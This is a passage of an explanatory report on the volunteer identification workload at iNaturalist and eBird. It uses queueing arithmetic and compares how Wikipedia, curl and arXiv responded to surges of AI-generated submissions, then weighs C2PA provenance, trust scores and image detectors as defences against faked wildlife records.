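### The people doing most of the work

The average number of identifications per insect identifier rose from 54 in 2014 to 322 in 2024. If these are running totals and not yearly counts, some of the rise would have happened even if nobody worked harder. It is clearer that the work is unevenly divided, since the 500 most active insect identifiers have made 49 million identifications between them. Co-author John Ascher has verified 1.7 million identifications of bees, wasps and ants.

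iNaturalist's image-recognition software helps these people with easy species, and Campbell and colleagues credit it with part of the fall in waiting times. It has not yet reduced the work of insect experts, according to Warburton and colleagues, because it suggests wrong names too confidently and other users then agree with them. The experts have to correct the result, which takes more than one person once several users have agreed.

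Several identifiers say they are cutting back. One specialist in *Identifications taking longer* used to identify every local record of a favourite group, but stopped after the 2025 City Nature Challenge brought what the specialist called an "avalanche" of poor records and a lot of cheating, and now only corrects wrong names that have reached Research Grade. Another said the event left them feeling there was no point. Harper wrote about burnout in 2022, after making over 80,000 identifications. A participant in *Accuracy Experiment* wrote "we are not waving, we are drowning" and said that new specialists were joining slowly while the backlog grew.

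This testimony comes from people who chose to write about the problem, so it can't show how many identifiers have left. Some of the slowdown in August 2025 was probably seasonal, since naturalists in the northern hemisphere spend the summer outdoors and upload their own photos. In a reply about iNaturalist's planned improvements in *Identifications taking longer*, one commenter predicted more identifications in autumn and winter. The commenter also argued that identifiers shouldn't feel they have to carry the whole burden, and should do what they can while still enjoying it.

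Most volunteers seem to enjoy identifying records. In December 2025, iNaturalist surveyed nearly 2,500 people who had each made at least 2,000 identifications. The most common enjoyment rating was 8 out of 10, according to a summary in the WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026). The biggest difficulty was poor evidence, such as blurry photos, and respondents also felt overwhelmed by the volume of records and the shortage of active identifiers. The summary doesn't list AI-generated images among the main complaints. But the survey went to people who had made thousands of identifications, so it probably missed many who had given up.

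It is uncertain whether new people are replacing those who leave. A participant in iNaturalist's *Blog Post Discussion* noticed that about 230 of the respondents had joined in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025, though the participant acknowledged that newer users have had less time to make 2,000 identifications. Recruitment can work, at least briefly. A user in *ID-a-thon Impact* reported that 5,000 people became identifiers during iNaturalist's first ID-a-thon, a month of identification activities that ended in January 2026, and that the number of records without any name fell by a third. Others in the thread wondered how much of this was due to the northern winter, and how many of the newcomers would still be identifying six months later.

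### An hour a week on eBird

eBird's reviewers have a smaller job, because its filters let about 94% of records through. Published figures allow a rough estimate of what remains. eBird grew from half a billion observations in March 2018 to the 2 billion that Birding Wire reports for June 2025, or slightly more than 200 million a year. If the filters flagged 6% of those, reviewers received about 12 million a year. At Kelling's average of 30 seconds each, that is about 100,000 hours of work, or 50 hours a year for each of 2,000 reviewers.

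The average of an hour a week probably understates the load. eBird now receives more records than it did in 2018, and an email exchange with an observer takes far longer than 30 seconds. Flagged records also bunch up during migration and in popular regions. Marie Hosch told 10,000 Birds that they began reviewing about a month after leaving high school, when the local reviewer moved to another state and handed the job to Hosch and another birdwatcher. In a region with two reviewers, losing one to a move or illness can halve the capacity. In the audit by Streby and colleagues, about a third of the unexpected records apparently received no scrutiny for months, which suggests that some queues were already slow in 2017.

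### Why waits rise steeply near full capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how a community that copes today can fall far behind after a small change. The arrival rate is the number of records that come in per day, and the service rate is the largest number that volunteers can settle per day. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. In the simplest model, records arrive at random, the time each one takes varies at random around an average, and one reviewer handles them in order:

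average time to a decision = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The table applies this to a reviewer who can settle 10 records a day.

| Records arriving per day | Utilisation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |
| 11 | 110% | None; the backlog grows by 1 record a day |

For a reviewer who can check 10 records a day, going from 5 incoming records a day to 8 adds only a few hours to the wait, but going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine days. This happens because spare time on a quiet day can't be saved for a busy one. Suppose a school trip produces 20 extra records. If the reviewer normally receives 5 a day, there is room for 5 more, so the extra records take four days to clear. At 9 a day they take 20 days. At 9.9 a day they take 200, and another school trip will probably add more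 records before then.

iNaturalist is not a single queue, of course. It has thousands of small ones, and a bird expert's free evening does nothing for the flies. Birds in California may have plenty of identifiers while fungi in Bolivia have almost none, so a figure for the whole site would hide the overloaded groups. Identifiers can also skip whatever they like. When a group is overloaded, its easy new records may still move quickly while the difficult ones wait indefinitely, which is how the four-hour median and the backlog can exist together.

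Volunteers can also raise the service rate by checking less carefully. One identifier in iNaturalist's *Blog Post Discussion* complained that many observers click "agree" to say thank you, and that most of this identifier's records therefore reach Research Grade on a single serious opinion. These agreements shorten the queue without a second check, so a shorter wait is an improvement only if the miss rate hasn't risen.

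### How much work fakes could add

The evidence on uploads, backlogs and burnout concerns ordinary growth, and most of the records involved are presumably genuine. Wildlife platforms have little data on how much work synthetic content creates. People had flagged roughly 1,400 iNaturalist images as AI-generated by July 2026, but that count doesn't measure the time spent on them. Even at an hour each, they would have taken 1,400 hours, while looking at a single month's 6 million uploads for 30 seconds each would take 50,000 hours. The fakes that people have noticed so far are therefore a tiny part of the workload, and the strain on identifiers has other causes.

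A modest share of fakes could still matter if each one took much longer to settle than an ordinary record. Suppose 1% of uploads are suspected fakes, each takes ten times as long, and the total number of uploads stays the same. For every 100 records, the work is then:

(99 × 1) + (1 × 10) = 109 units instead of 100

If 1% of records take ten times as long to check as an ordinary record, the total work rises by 9%. If an ordinary record takes 30 seconds, each of the slower ones takes five minutes, which is enough time to open the account history, run a reverse image search and leave the observer a question. A disputed case with several people arguing in the comments would take longer.

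If each record takes 9% more work, the reviewer who receives 9 records a day can check about 9.2 a day instead of 10. Utilisation rises from 90% to 98%, and the average time to a decision rises from one day to about six. The simple formula understates the delay because one long case holds up every record behind it. Allowing for that raises the average to more than nine days.

The extra work depends on how many records people suspect, whether or not those records are fake. If identifiers in the example caught every fake but also suspected 2% of the genuine photos, they would investigate about 3% of all uploads and have 27% more work. The reviewer could then settle fewer than 8 records a day and would fall further behind every day. False-alarm rates in the tests of human judgement were far higher than 2%.

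Reviewers' workload is a poor warning sign for the fakes that are hardest to catch. A fake that nobody suspects takes no longer to review than any other record, so convincing fakes could enter the data without lengthening the queue. On eBird, many invented sightings of common birds would pass the filters and add almost nothing to the reviewers' work.

### Losing 200 of the most active identifiers

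The 2,000 most active people in Campbell's data made 75% of the identifications. If 200 typical members of this group stopped, iNaturalist would lose a tenth of that share, or 7.5% of its identifications. The table shows the effect of this loss, calculated with the simple formula, if the whole site worked like the single reviewer who receives 9 records a day.

| Change | Records settled per day | Average time to a decision |
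|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 day |
| 200 identifiers leave | 9.25 | 4 days |
| 1% suspected fakes, each taking ten times as long | 9.2 | 6 days |
| Both | 8.5 | None; the backlog grows by about 1 record every two days |

The reviewer could handle either change alone, with longer waits, but not both. The two changes could easily happen together, since identifiers who already feel overwhelmed may be more likely to leave if they also have to argue about whether photos are real.

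The loss would be larger if the 200 were the most prolific of the 2,000. If they made a third of the group's identifications, the site would lose 25% of all its identifications, and the backlog would grow even without any fakes. The loss would also affect some species more than others. Other people could identify the mallards, but the site might lose the only person able to identify a particular family of flies.

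Replacing 200 such specialists with beginners would be hard. Each of the 500 most active insect identifiers has made at least 27,000 identifications, so 200 of them have made at least 5.4 million. The 5,000 newcomers from the ID-a-thon would need to make 1,080 each to match that minimum. They could do so if they stay, and sorting unnamed records into plants and insects saves specialists some time, but it wouldn't replace the specialists' knowledge of what a mantis's antennae should look like.

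## What happened to Wikipedia, curl and arXiv when AI submissions rose

Volunteers also check much of what strangers send to Wikipedia and to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. At curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, a team of seven checks reports of security flaws. All three have received large numbers of AI-generated submissions, but nobody has yet measured a comparable rise on iNaturalist or eBird. Wikipedia, curl and arXiv all still operate, but each had to change its rules. Curl and arXiv received more submissions after changing theirs than before.

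### Wikipedia's faster deletions

Anyone can write a Wikipedia article, and other volunteers decide whether it stays. Normally they discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. In August 2025, English Wikipedia editors adopted a rule that lets administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages, skip this discussion if an article clearly came from a language model and its author never reviewed it. One editor complained that the "lies and fake references" in AI text took experienced people an enormous amount of time to clean up.

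According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, administrators look for three main signs: text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "I hope that helps!"; citations of works that don't exist; and citations that make no sense, for example because they name the wrong authors. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of a computer science article that cites research on beetles.

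All of these signs are easy to confirm, and they suggest that nobody read the text before posting it. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing also lists many weaker ones, mostly habits of style. People write that way too, so those signs don't justify speedy deletion on their own. A high score from AI-detection software isn't enough either, as 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. This strict rule for speedy deletion keeps the false rejection rate low but raises the miss rate. A contributor can get around it by deleting the chatbot's closing line and making sure the references exist.

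### Why a real source can take longer to check than an invented one

The best figures on what the rule misses come from Wiki Education, whose courses bring in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that staff ran all 3,078 new articles from the organisation's programmes since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. About half the staff then spent a month reading the 178 articles.

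They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had any. More than two-thirds, at least 119 articles, contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the sources didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Few of those articles would have qualified for speedy deletion unless they also contained chatbot phrases.

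An editor can usually expose an invented citation by searching for its title. To show that a real source doesn't support a sentence, the editor has to get the source, which may be a book or a paywalled paper, and read enough of it to be sure the information isn't there. The sentence may still be true, so the editor then has to look for another source or risk deleting a fact.

Suppose an article has 30 sentences that each cite a different source. If checking that a source exists takes a minute, an editor needs half an hour at most and can stop at the first invented one. If reading a source takes ten minutes, checking every sentence against its source takes five hours. The person who pasted in the text may have spent a few minutes on it. Wiki Education's staff concluded that they could have researched and written such articles themselves in far less time than they spent verifying them.

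林 describes a Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* in which AI-written paragraphs cited documents in German and French. The documents exist, but they are off topic, and the French one is about a different organism. An editor who only checked that the links worked would have found nothing wrong.

Wiki Education's staff read only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so their figures don't show how much AI text it missed. The post also gives no failure rate for unflagged articles. Students misread sources without AI too, so some of the two-thirds might have failed anyway. But ordinary carelessness seems very unlikely to make nearly every cited sentence in an article fail.

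### Making contributors do the checking

Faster deletion did not relieve Wikipedia's editors for long. On March 20, 2026, they banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. The previous guideline had only covered new articles written from scratch. According to an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports to administrators were increasingly about language models, and "editors were being overwhelmed". *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and most supported the ban. Editors may still use language models for translation, and to suggest changes to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

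A ban doesn't help anyone find AI-generated text or check it. A separate guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, addresses the work of checking. Once the community has established that someone has a history of using AI, editors may undo that person's contributions without reviewing them if the contributions match the timing and pattern of edits that very likely came from AI. If that person is the only significant author of a page, an editor can nominate it for deletion, and an administrator can delete it after five days if nobody has objected. Anyone can restore the material but must first check it against its sources.

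This makes removal much less work, because editors investigate a contributor once instead of reading the source behind every sentence. It also removes some accurate text, just as the 1962 rejection of the Hastings Rarities may have discarded genuine records. Before the guideline, Wiki Education had proposed deleting several articles because their AI-written content was fabricated, but other editors cancelled the proposals. Under the new procedure, an editor who cancels a deletion also becomes responsible for checking the text.

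Wiki Education now does something similar with its own students. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the student can, the text may go back. Students also receive training, and they get an automatic email when Pangram flags their work, often during early exercises that never reach a live article.

In the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors, and the AI detector Pangram flagged text that 5% of its participants had added to live articles. Staff had expected about 25% based on the earlier trend. By mid-2026, the share of students' work that Pangram flagged, mostly drafts and exercises, had fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group of unwarned students, and some students may have learned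 to disguise AI text instead of avoiding it. Wiki Education acknowledges having no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

At a panel in September 2026, Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but still usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross explains that editors used to judge how far to trust newcomers by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, a test that chatbots have made nearly useless.

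### curl stops paying for reports

In April 2019, curl began a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report security flaws. By January 2026 it had led to 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000. But by early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine flaw. Three or four of the seven people on the security team typically spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on a report, according to CoClaw, a website that summarised posts by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. That amounts to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report, or between 30 and 240 hours for each genuine flaw, since only one report in 20 described one.

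The team could not safely ignore the reports, because a real security flaw in curl can affect many other programs. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg first tried several simpler measures. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough.

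Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. The project said in its notice that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

The junk reports stopped, but Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate of earlier years. Between 15% and 16% now described a real vulnerability, and many more described an ordinary bug. Almost all the reporters seemed to have used AI, and most of the reports were very good.

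The table shows the effect over a period in which curl would have received 100 reports at its 2025 pace. It uses the 5% figure from early July 2025 and 15.5% for 2026, and assumes that each report takes as long to check as it did in 2025.

| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Genuine vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
| Other reports | 95 | 169 |
| Hours spent checking | 150 to 1,200 | 300 to 2,400 |
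| Hours per genuine vulnerability | 30 to 240 | 10 to 77 |

The curl team now finds about three times as many real flaws per hour of checking, which is good for curl's users. But it has twice as much to check and about six times as many flaws to fix. In the queue model, a team that was already busy 90% of the time would fall behind if its work doubled, however good the reports were. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the 87 found through the bounty in almost seven years, and predicted that the strain on maintainers would worsen. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend.

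It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. In March 2026 curl also returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports, after trying GitHub, and AI tools were getting better at finding flaws. Even before the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent junk hoping for money, while better tools improved everyone else's reports. The volume of reports doubled without the bounty, so the money can't have been the main reason for it.

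### arXiv limits how often people can submit

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In September 2026 it received 40,363. The number of submissions took eight years to double the first time and only two years the second. In September 2026 they led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. If the average ticket took ten minutes, that would be 1,500 hours of work in a month for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

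These figures don't show what share of the papers were bad, and nobody has published a figure for arXiv like curl's 5%. AI also speeds up sound research, and arXiv allows authors to use it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) blames AI for most of the growth and says it makes it easy to flood the site with "boilerplate papers". Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, has described some of the rejected papers as "really really egregious", in a comment reproduced by Economist Writing Every Day.

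arXiv had already been tightening its rules. In October 2025 it began to require proof of peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder notes that such papers had never officially been among the types arXiv accepts, but moderators used to let some through. Singh (2025) describes the underlying problem as one in which good presentation no longer means what it used to. A moderator who once took a polished survey as a sign of work now has to look for the work itself.

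In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Sigurðsson said the aim was largely to discourage people who keep trying after a rejection. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could enforce it at such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Like Wikipedia's speedy-deletion rule, the ban works best against faults that are easy to prove. An author who cites a real paper for something it doesn't contain is much less likely to be caught.

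On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submitters also can't have more than three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause trouble, so moderators only had to limit those few.

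Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, another record and 4.4% more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. The cap clearly didn't bring the total down, but one month is too little to show what would have happened without it.

A simple formula helps explain why:

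papers submitted = number of submitters × average papers per submitter

The cap limits only how many papers each person can submit, so it hardly affects the total if AI mainly allows many more people to write one paper each. Because it applies to the submitter and not to all of a paper's authors, co-authors can also take turns submitting, as telescoper points out.

Avasthi objects that arXiv now lets its moderators' time determine how much science it publishes. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, but would have to hold back a third good paper until the next month. The criticism is fair because the cap applies regardless of quality. But without enough moderators, papers would have to wait in a queue or be posted with less scrutiny, and Avasthi agrees that the load on the volunteer-run system is huge. Rejected papers count toward the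 cap, so authors at least have a reason to submit their best work first.

### Which of these conditions hold on wildlife platforms

Wikipedia, curl and arXiv differ from each other almost as much as they differ from iNaturalist and eBird. The table compares the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| | Motives for careless or false submissions | How a checker can test one | What a wrongful refusal costs |
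|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Course assignments, promotion, a wish to help | Read the cited source | Text that someone else can rewrite |
| curl | Cash, until January 2026 | Examine and run the code | A flaw that someone else may report |
| arXiv | A longer list of papers | Judge the paper, usually without repeating the research | A delay, or publication elsewhere |
| iNaturalist and eBird | Class quotas, rankings, a wish for better photos | Judge the photo and whether the claim is plausible | A sighting that nobody can repeat |

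Wiki Education's students are probably the most useful comparison for incentives. curl could remove its cash rewards, but iNaturalist pays nobody. eBird could drop its prizes and public rankings, which might deter some cheats, but many honest birdwatchers enjoy them. Neither change would have stopped the photographer of the Brazilian oriole. Wiki Education's students also mostly meant well, and they responded to early warnings. Some of iNaturalist's worst records come from students with quotas to fill, so teachers could explain the rules and review suspicious uploads before volunteers have to. iNaturalist would need to know which accounts belong to which class.

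A check on eBird takes about 30 seconds on average, while curl's team spends hours on a report. But the eBird check tests whether a record is plausible, which is easier than testing whether it is true, so wildlife platforms are less well protected than its speed suggests. curl's team can find out whether a reported flaw exists, and a Wikipedia editor can open the cited book. A reviewer who sees a plausible report of a Barn Swallow can't go back and confirm it, because the bird has gone. Like a Wikipedia sentence that cites a real but irrelevant source, a fabricated record with a convincing photo appears to be supported, but a wildlife identifier often has nothing further to check.

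Wikipedia's signs for speedy deletion would only partly work for wildlife images. An AI tool's visible label or a mantis with impossible anatomy is as easy to act on as a leftover chatbot phrase, but a sparrow edited to have one extra stripe is harder. If wildlife fakes resemble the articles in Wiki Education's review, only a small minority will be blatant, and a rule that covers only those will miss most fakes.

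iNaturalist and eBird do have the power to refuse records, and eBird can already hide everything from an account that breaks its rules. Presumptive removal would suit an account with several proven fakes, where checking hundreds of other records one by one would take too long. But it would cost more than on Wikipedia when it went wrong. Someone can write a deleted paragraph again from the same source, but nobody can go back to see last May's late Fox Sparrow. The platforms would therefore need to hide such records instead of deleting them, so that an observer with good evidence could have them restored.

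A cap on uploads would suit iNaturalist poorly. Its 400,000 monthly contributors add about 15 records each on average, but a few upload hundreds, and some of those few are the specialists the site depends on. A limit low enough to reduce the total would affect them first. It would also do little to stop someone who submits fake records slowly. The team that audited eBird spread its invented records over 196 accounts, each of which submitted about two checklists a month, so even arXiv's limit of two would barely have slowed the team down. A much higher limit could still stop a single account from posting thousands of generated images in a day.

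Curl's workload doubled even as the reports it received improved. AI tools that help more people photograph and name what they see could likewise double the work of iNaturalist's identifiers, even if every new record were honest. A backlog at iNaturalist would be less dangerous for most records, because attackers can exploit a security flaw in curl until it is fixed. But curl's team only has to fix a flaw once, while every new photo of a difficult fly needs its own identification.

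Wiki Education's practice of asking contributors to supply the proof may transfer best. An identifier with doubts could ask for the unedited file or another photo from the same encounter, and leave the record undecided until it arrived. Many people take several pictures of an interesting animal, so an honest observer could often answer in a minute. But the great majority of eBird records have no photo, so most observers there would have nothing to send.

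## Whether proof of origin, reputation and automated checks would help

Identifiers ask for an unedited file only after a photo makes them suspicious. Lees and co-authors want the platforms to check images routinely. In their commentary, they call for authentication, metadata checks, education and software run by the platforms to detect AI content, according to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*.

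The image checks all work on photos and recordings, so even perfect ones would not catch an invented sighting entered on eBird as a single line of text.

### The platforms' editing rules

iNaturalist set out which edits it accepts in October 2025, and eBird now has a similar policy for its own checklists and the Macaulay Library. They agree on most points but differ on noise reduction.

| Edit | eBird | iNaturalist |
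|---|---|---|
| Cropping and moderate changes to exposure or colour | Allowed | Allowed |
| Removing a branch in front of the bird | Banned | Banned |
| Enlarging a small photo with AI | Banned | Banned |
| AI noise reduction in a photo | Only at very low levels | Allowed |
| Cleaning up a sound recording | Light filters only, no noise reduction | Filters that isolate a sound allowed |

On eBird, curators and reviewers enforce the rules with two tags. They mark real photos and recordings "Over-edited" if someone has processed them too heavily. These files stay public, but the tag warns scientists that they are less reliable, and eBird encourages contributors to upload less edited versions. They mark files "Artificial" if they are mostly AI-generated, or so altered that they no longer reliably show what was there. Only the contributor and Cornell Lab staff can see these files.

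A contributor who corrects a single mistake faces no further consequences. Someone who receives several Artificial tags, or refuses to fix the files, can have all their checklists and media hidden. Contributors can appeal a tag through a form.

Any iNaturalist user can flag a photo as artificially generated, which immediately hides it and drops the record to Casual. For a real photo that someone has edited too much, users are supposed to vote that the evidence is inaccurate, which lets others disagree. Observers can contest a flag, and iNaturalist usually warns people before suspending them, according to iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*. Flagging is faster than waiting for a curator, but one person's mistake can hide a real photo until someone corrects it.

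The rules should work best against innocent alterations. AI text from Wiki Education's students dropped after training and warnings, which is an encouraging precedent. The rules should do less to stop deliberate fakers, who risk a tag only if someone notices the fake.

The rules are also written as if photographers choose their edits. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a forum thread about how to apply the rules, a user who identifies anoles, a group of small lizards, describes blurry photos showing stripes that no local species should have. All the photos came from recent Samsung Galaxy phones. The identifier suspects that the phones' automatic processing adds the stripes but had no Galaxy to test. iNaturalist asks users to accept phones' automatic enhancements unless the changes have clearly made the evidence inaccurate, so this identifier names the lizards only as far as seems safe,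 often to genus.

One participant in the thread wanted every AI-edited image to come with its unaltered original. That would work for a photo edited on a computer, but a phone that processes the picture before saving it may leave no original to post. Another participant asked for "best practices, not barriers", pointing out that a phone is the only camera many observers can afford.

### How C2PA records where a file came from

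The camera metadata that eBird asks photographers to preserve, and may later use to verify images, is easy to rewrite. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for provenance data that reveals tampering. The public name for this data is Content Credentials. As C2PA (2025) describes it, a photo's history builds up in stages:

1. When someone takes a photo, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
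2. The camera puts the hash in a manifest, a record of how the file was made, and signs it digitally. A certificate links the signature to a product whose security C2PA's programme has assessed.
3. An independent service can add a time stamp, which proves that the file existed at that moment. This needs an internet connection. A camera in a remote forest can get the stamp later, but it then proves only that the photo existed by the later time.
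4. If the photographer edits the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program lists the changes in a new manifest and links it to the earlier one. An AI generator can even include the prompt.
5. When the photographer uploads the file, the platform can recalculate the hash, check the signatures and read the history.

TikTok reads this data at upload and labels AI-generated videos automatically, according to IPTC (2026), an organisation that sets technical standards for news media. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all add Content Credentials to images their AI tools generate. A wildlife platform could run the same check and, if it finds an AI label, ask for the original photo before publishing the record. This could prevent many innocent mistakes like the Brazilian blackbird, if the photographer used a tool that signs its output and left the data in the file.

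The check would be less useful for other files.

| File uploaded | What the check would find | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photo from a camera that signs its files | A valid signature from the camera | Whether the species name is right |
| The same photo after AI editing in a supporting program | A list of the edits | Whether they changed the animal's features |
| Signed photo changed in a program that ignores the standard | A signature that no longer matches | Whether the change was a harmless crop |
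| AI image with its data intact | A statement that AI made it | Little that matters |
| Any image with its data removed | Nothing | Whether it is real |
| Photo of a screen, taken with a signing camera | A valid signature from the camera | That the animal was on a screen |

### Missing data and photographs of screens

Anyone can remove Content Credentials, for example by saving a screenshot. IPTC says the data is removable by design because many programs and websites have legitimate reasons to strip metadata. Blocking files whose metadata labels them as AI-generated therefore "wouldn't stop a determined person", as a participant in *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test* put it.

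Platforms can't treat missing provenance data as a sign of fraud, since most honest photos don't have it. By July 2026, devices that could sign photos included Google's Pixel phones and some expensive cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony. Canon offered its system specifically to news organisations. IPTC expects people to grow more suspicious of files without provenance data as signing spreads. On a wildlife platform, that suspicion would fall on people with older phones and anyone who uploads photos taken before the provenance standard existed.

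Invisible watermarks and fingerprints can sometimes restore lost data. A watermark hides an identifier in the picture itself, while a fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture's content. Software can use either one to look up a copy of the manifest, if somebody stored one. Both methods can still work after a picture is cropped or captured in a screenshot, but they produce false matches and miss real ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match made by fingerprint.

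iNaturalist may also be discarding the evidence. In spring 2026, a participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* wrote that its upload process removes C2PA data and doesn't save it anywhere else. It treats ordinary camera metadata differently: the site strips it from the file but displays it on the photo's page, according to *Is EXIF data automatically stripped from uploaded photos*. iNaturalist's help pages on editing and AI flags don't mention C2PA, so it is unclear whether the upload process has changed since. Observers who keep their original files can still prove where a photo came from, but identifiers have to ask for them.

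To add checks at upload, iNaturalist would need to read the data before stripping it and show the result on the record. A signed time and place would be valuable because identifiers now mostly take the observer's word for both. But observers often hide the exact location of a threatened species, so iNaturalist would also have to protect locations. The standard allows people to redact such details, though IPTC says few tools support this properly yet.

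Photographing a screen defeats the system without breaking its security. A faker displays a generated bird on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its files. The file correctly shows that the camera took the picture, and any time and place it includes are when and where the screen was photographed. A faker could take a laptop to a suitable lake to make the location plausible. Identifiers might notice glare or the screen's pixels, but a small, slightly blurred bird would be harder to judge. A volunteer who has curated iNaturalist records for Surrey since 2019 reports in *AI edited vs AI generated images* having seen only a few obvious photos of screens. Fakers have had little reason to use this method so far, because unsigned files are just as acceptable.

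C2PA could therefore catch many careless uploads and help honest observers defend surprising records. It would be much less effective against deliberate fakers, and it would not help with genuine photos that have been misidentified.

### Should observers have a trust score?

Another remedy is to judge the observer as well as the image. Participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* suggested giving users a trust score based on their past records. The score could flag a new account that posts ten rarities, including records without photos. Reviewers might also ask well-known observers fewer questions. eBird's reviewers already do this informally by asking regular, careful observers for less evidence of minor rarities.

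According to one participant, iNaturalist has opposed trust scores more than once. Another objected that researchers have to decide for themselves whom to trust, and that no single score would suit them all. A botanist who is excellent at identifying orchids may be poor at identifying flies. A score would also disadvantage beginners who take good photos, even though a visitor's first upload may be the only record of a rare beetle.

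A score can count only the fakes that somebody catches:

chance of a clean record = (1 − share of fakes caught) ^ number of fakes

If the community catches 2% of convincing fakes, an account that posts 50 of them has about a 36% chance of never being caught. That account would look like one with 50 good records. An honest observer could also lose reputation points for unusual discoveries that reviewers wrongly rejected.

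A reputation score would also do little about altered records. A photographer with ten years of excellent sightings may start using a new enhancement tool, and identifiers would be less likely to question the altered photos because of the photographer's good reputation. It is safer to use an account's history to choose which records to check, as identifiers already do, than to let a high score replace the check.

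### What automated image checks can catch

When an observer uploads a photo, species-recognition software like Merlin's could compare it with the name they entered and prompt them to check any mismatch. This would catch some misidentified records before they reached a volunteer, and it would take an honest observer only a few seconds.

Tests of image-recognition software can overstate its accuracy. The Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* describes a test on more than 6.2 million images of almost 18,000 species, taken from accepted records on iRecord, a British recording site, and on other sites that share data with it. Accepted records also help train the software, so it could learn the volunteers' mistakes and then score well by repeating them.

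Recognition software identifies what the picture shows, so it may make records with altered pictures less accurate. Lees and co-authors expect that it would misidentify the oriole in their altered picture. If a photographer uploaded that picture under the correct name, epaulet oriole, the software would probably suggest changing the name to red-winged blackbird.

Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in images from its AI tools, and anyone can ask Gemini to look for it. According to IPTC, OpenAI has announced that it will use SynthID too. But a participant in *AI edited vs AI generated images* points out that Gemini doesn't distinguish between an image that AI generated and a real photo that AI edited. Identifiers need to know the difference because iNaturalist asks them to flag the first and vote on the second. The check also misses images from AI tools that don't add the watermark.

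General detectors look for statistical traces of AI in any image. Digital Camera World notes that the large number of AI tools makes detection difficult, and a forum participant warns that detectors quickly become outdated. If fakes were rare, most of the images flagged by even a good detector would be real.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 new images (0.1%) are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real images. It flags 90 fakes and 999 real photos:

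share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flagged photos would therefore be genuine. That share depends heavily on how common fakes are and how often the detector flags genuine photos. In every row below, the detector catches 90% of the fakes.

| Images that are fake | Real images wrongly flagged | Flags per 100,000 images | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
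| 0.1% | 1% | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 190 | 47% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,890 | 48% |
| 5% | 1% | 5,450 | 83% |

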